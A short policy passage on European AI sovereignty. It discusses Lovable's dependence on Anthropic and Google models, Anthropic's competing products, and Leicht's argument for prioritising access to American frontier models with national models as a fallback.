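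The objection is that a company building on someone else's model depends on a possible competitor. *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) gives the example of Lovable, a Swedish company valued at $6.6 billion that lets people create apps by chatting with an AI. Lovable sends its users' requests to models from Anthropic and Google. In April 2026, images appeared online of an Anthropic tool that did much the same thing as Lovable. A few weeks later, Anthropic launched a legal software product that competed with several of its own customers. This is good evidence of a commercial risk, though Lovable can switch between suppliers.

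*Against Comparative Advantage* takes a position in between. It argues that access to American frontier models should remain the priority, with national models as a fallback that is always available. Leicht worries that governments will protect such models by making businesses and officials use them even when foreign ones are better.

Leicht also argues that applications would not be enough, and a country would need its own frontier laboratory, if the best models gave their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States could not be trusted to share them. He doubts that governments would ever pay for such a laboratory, and a forced transfer of existing weights wouldn't provide one.
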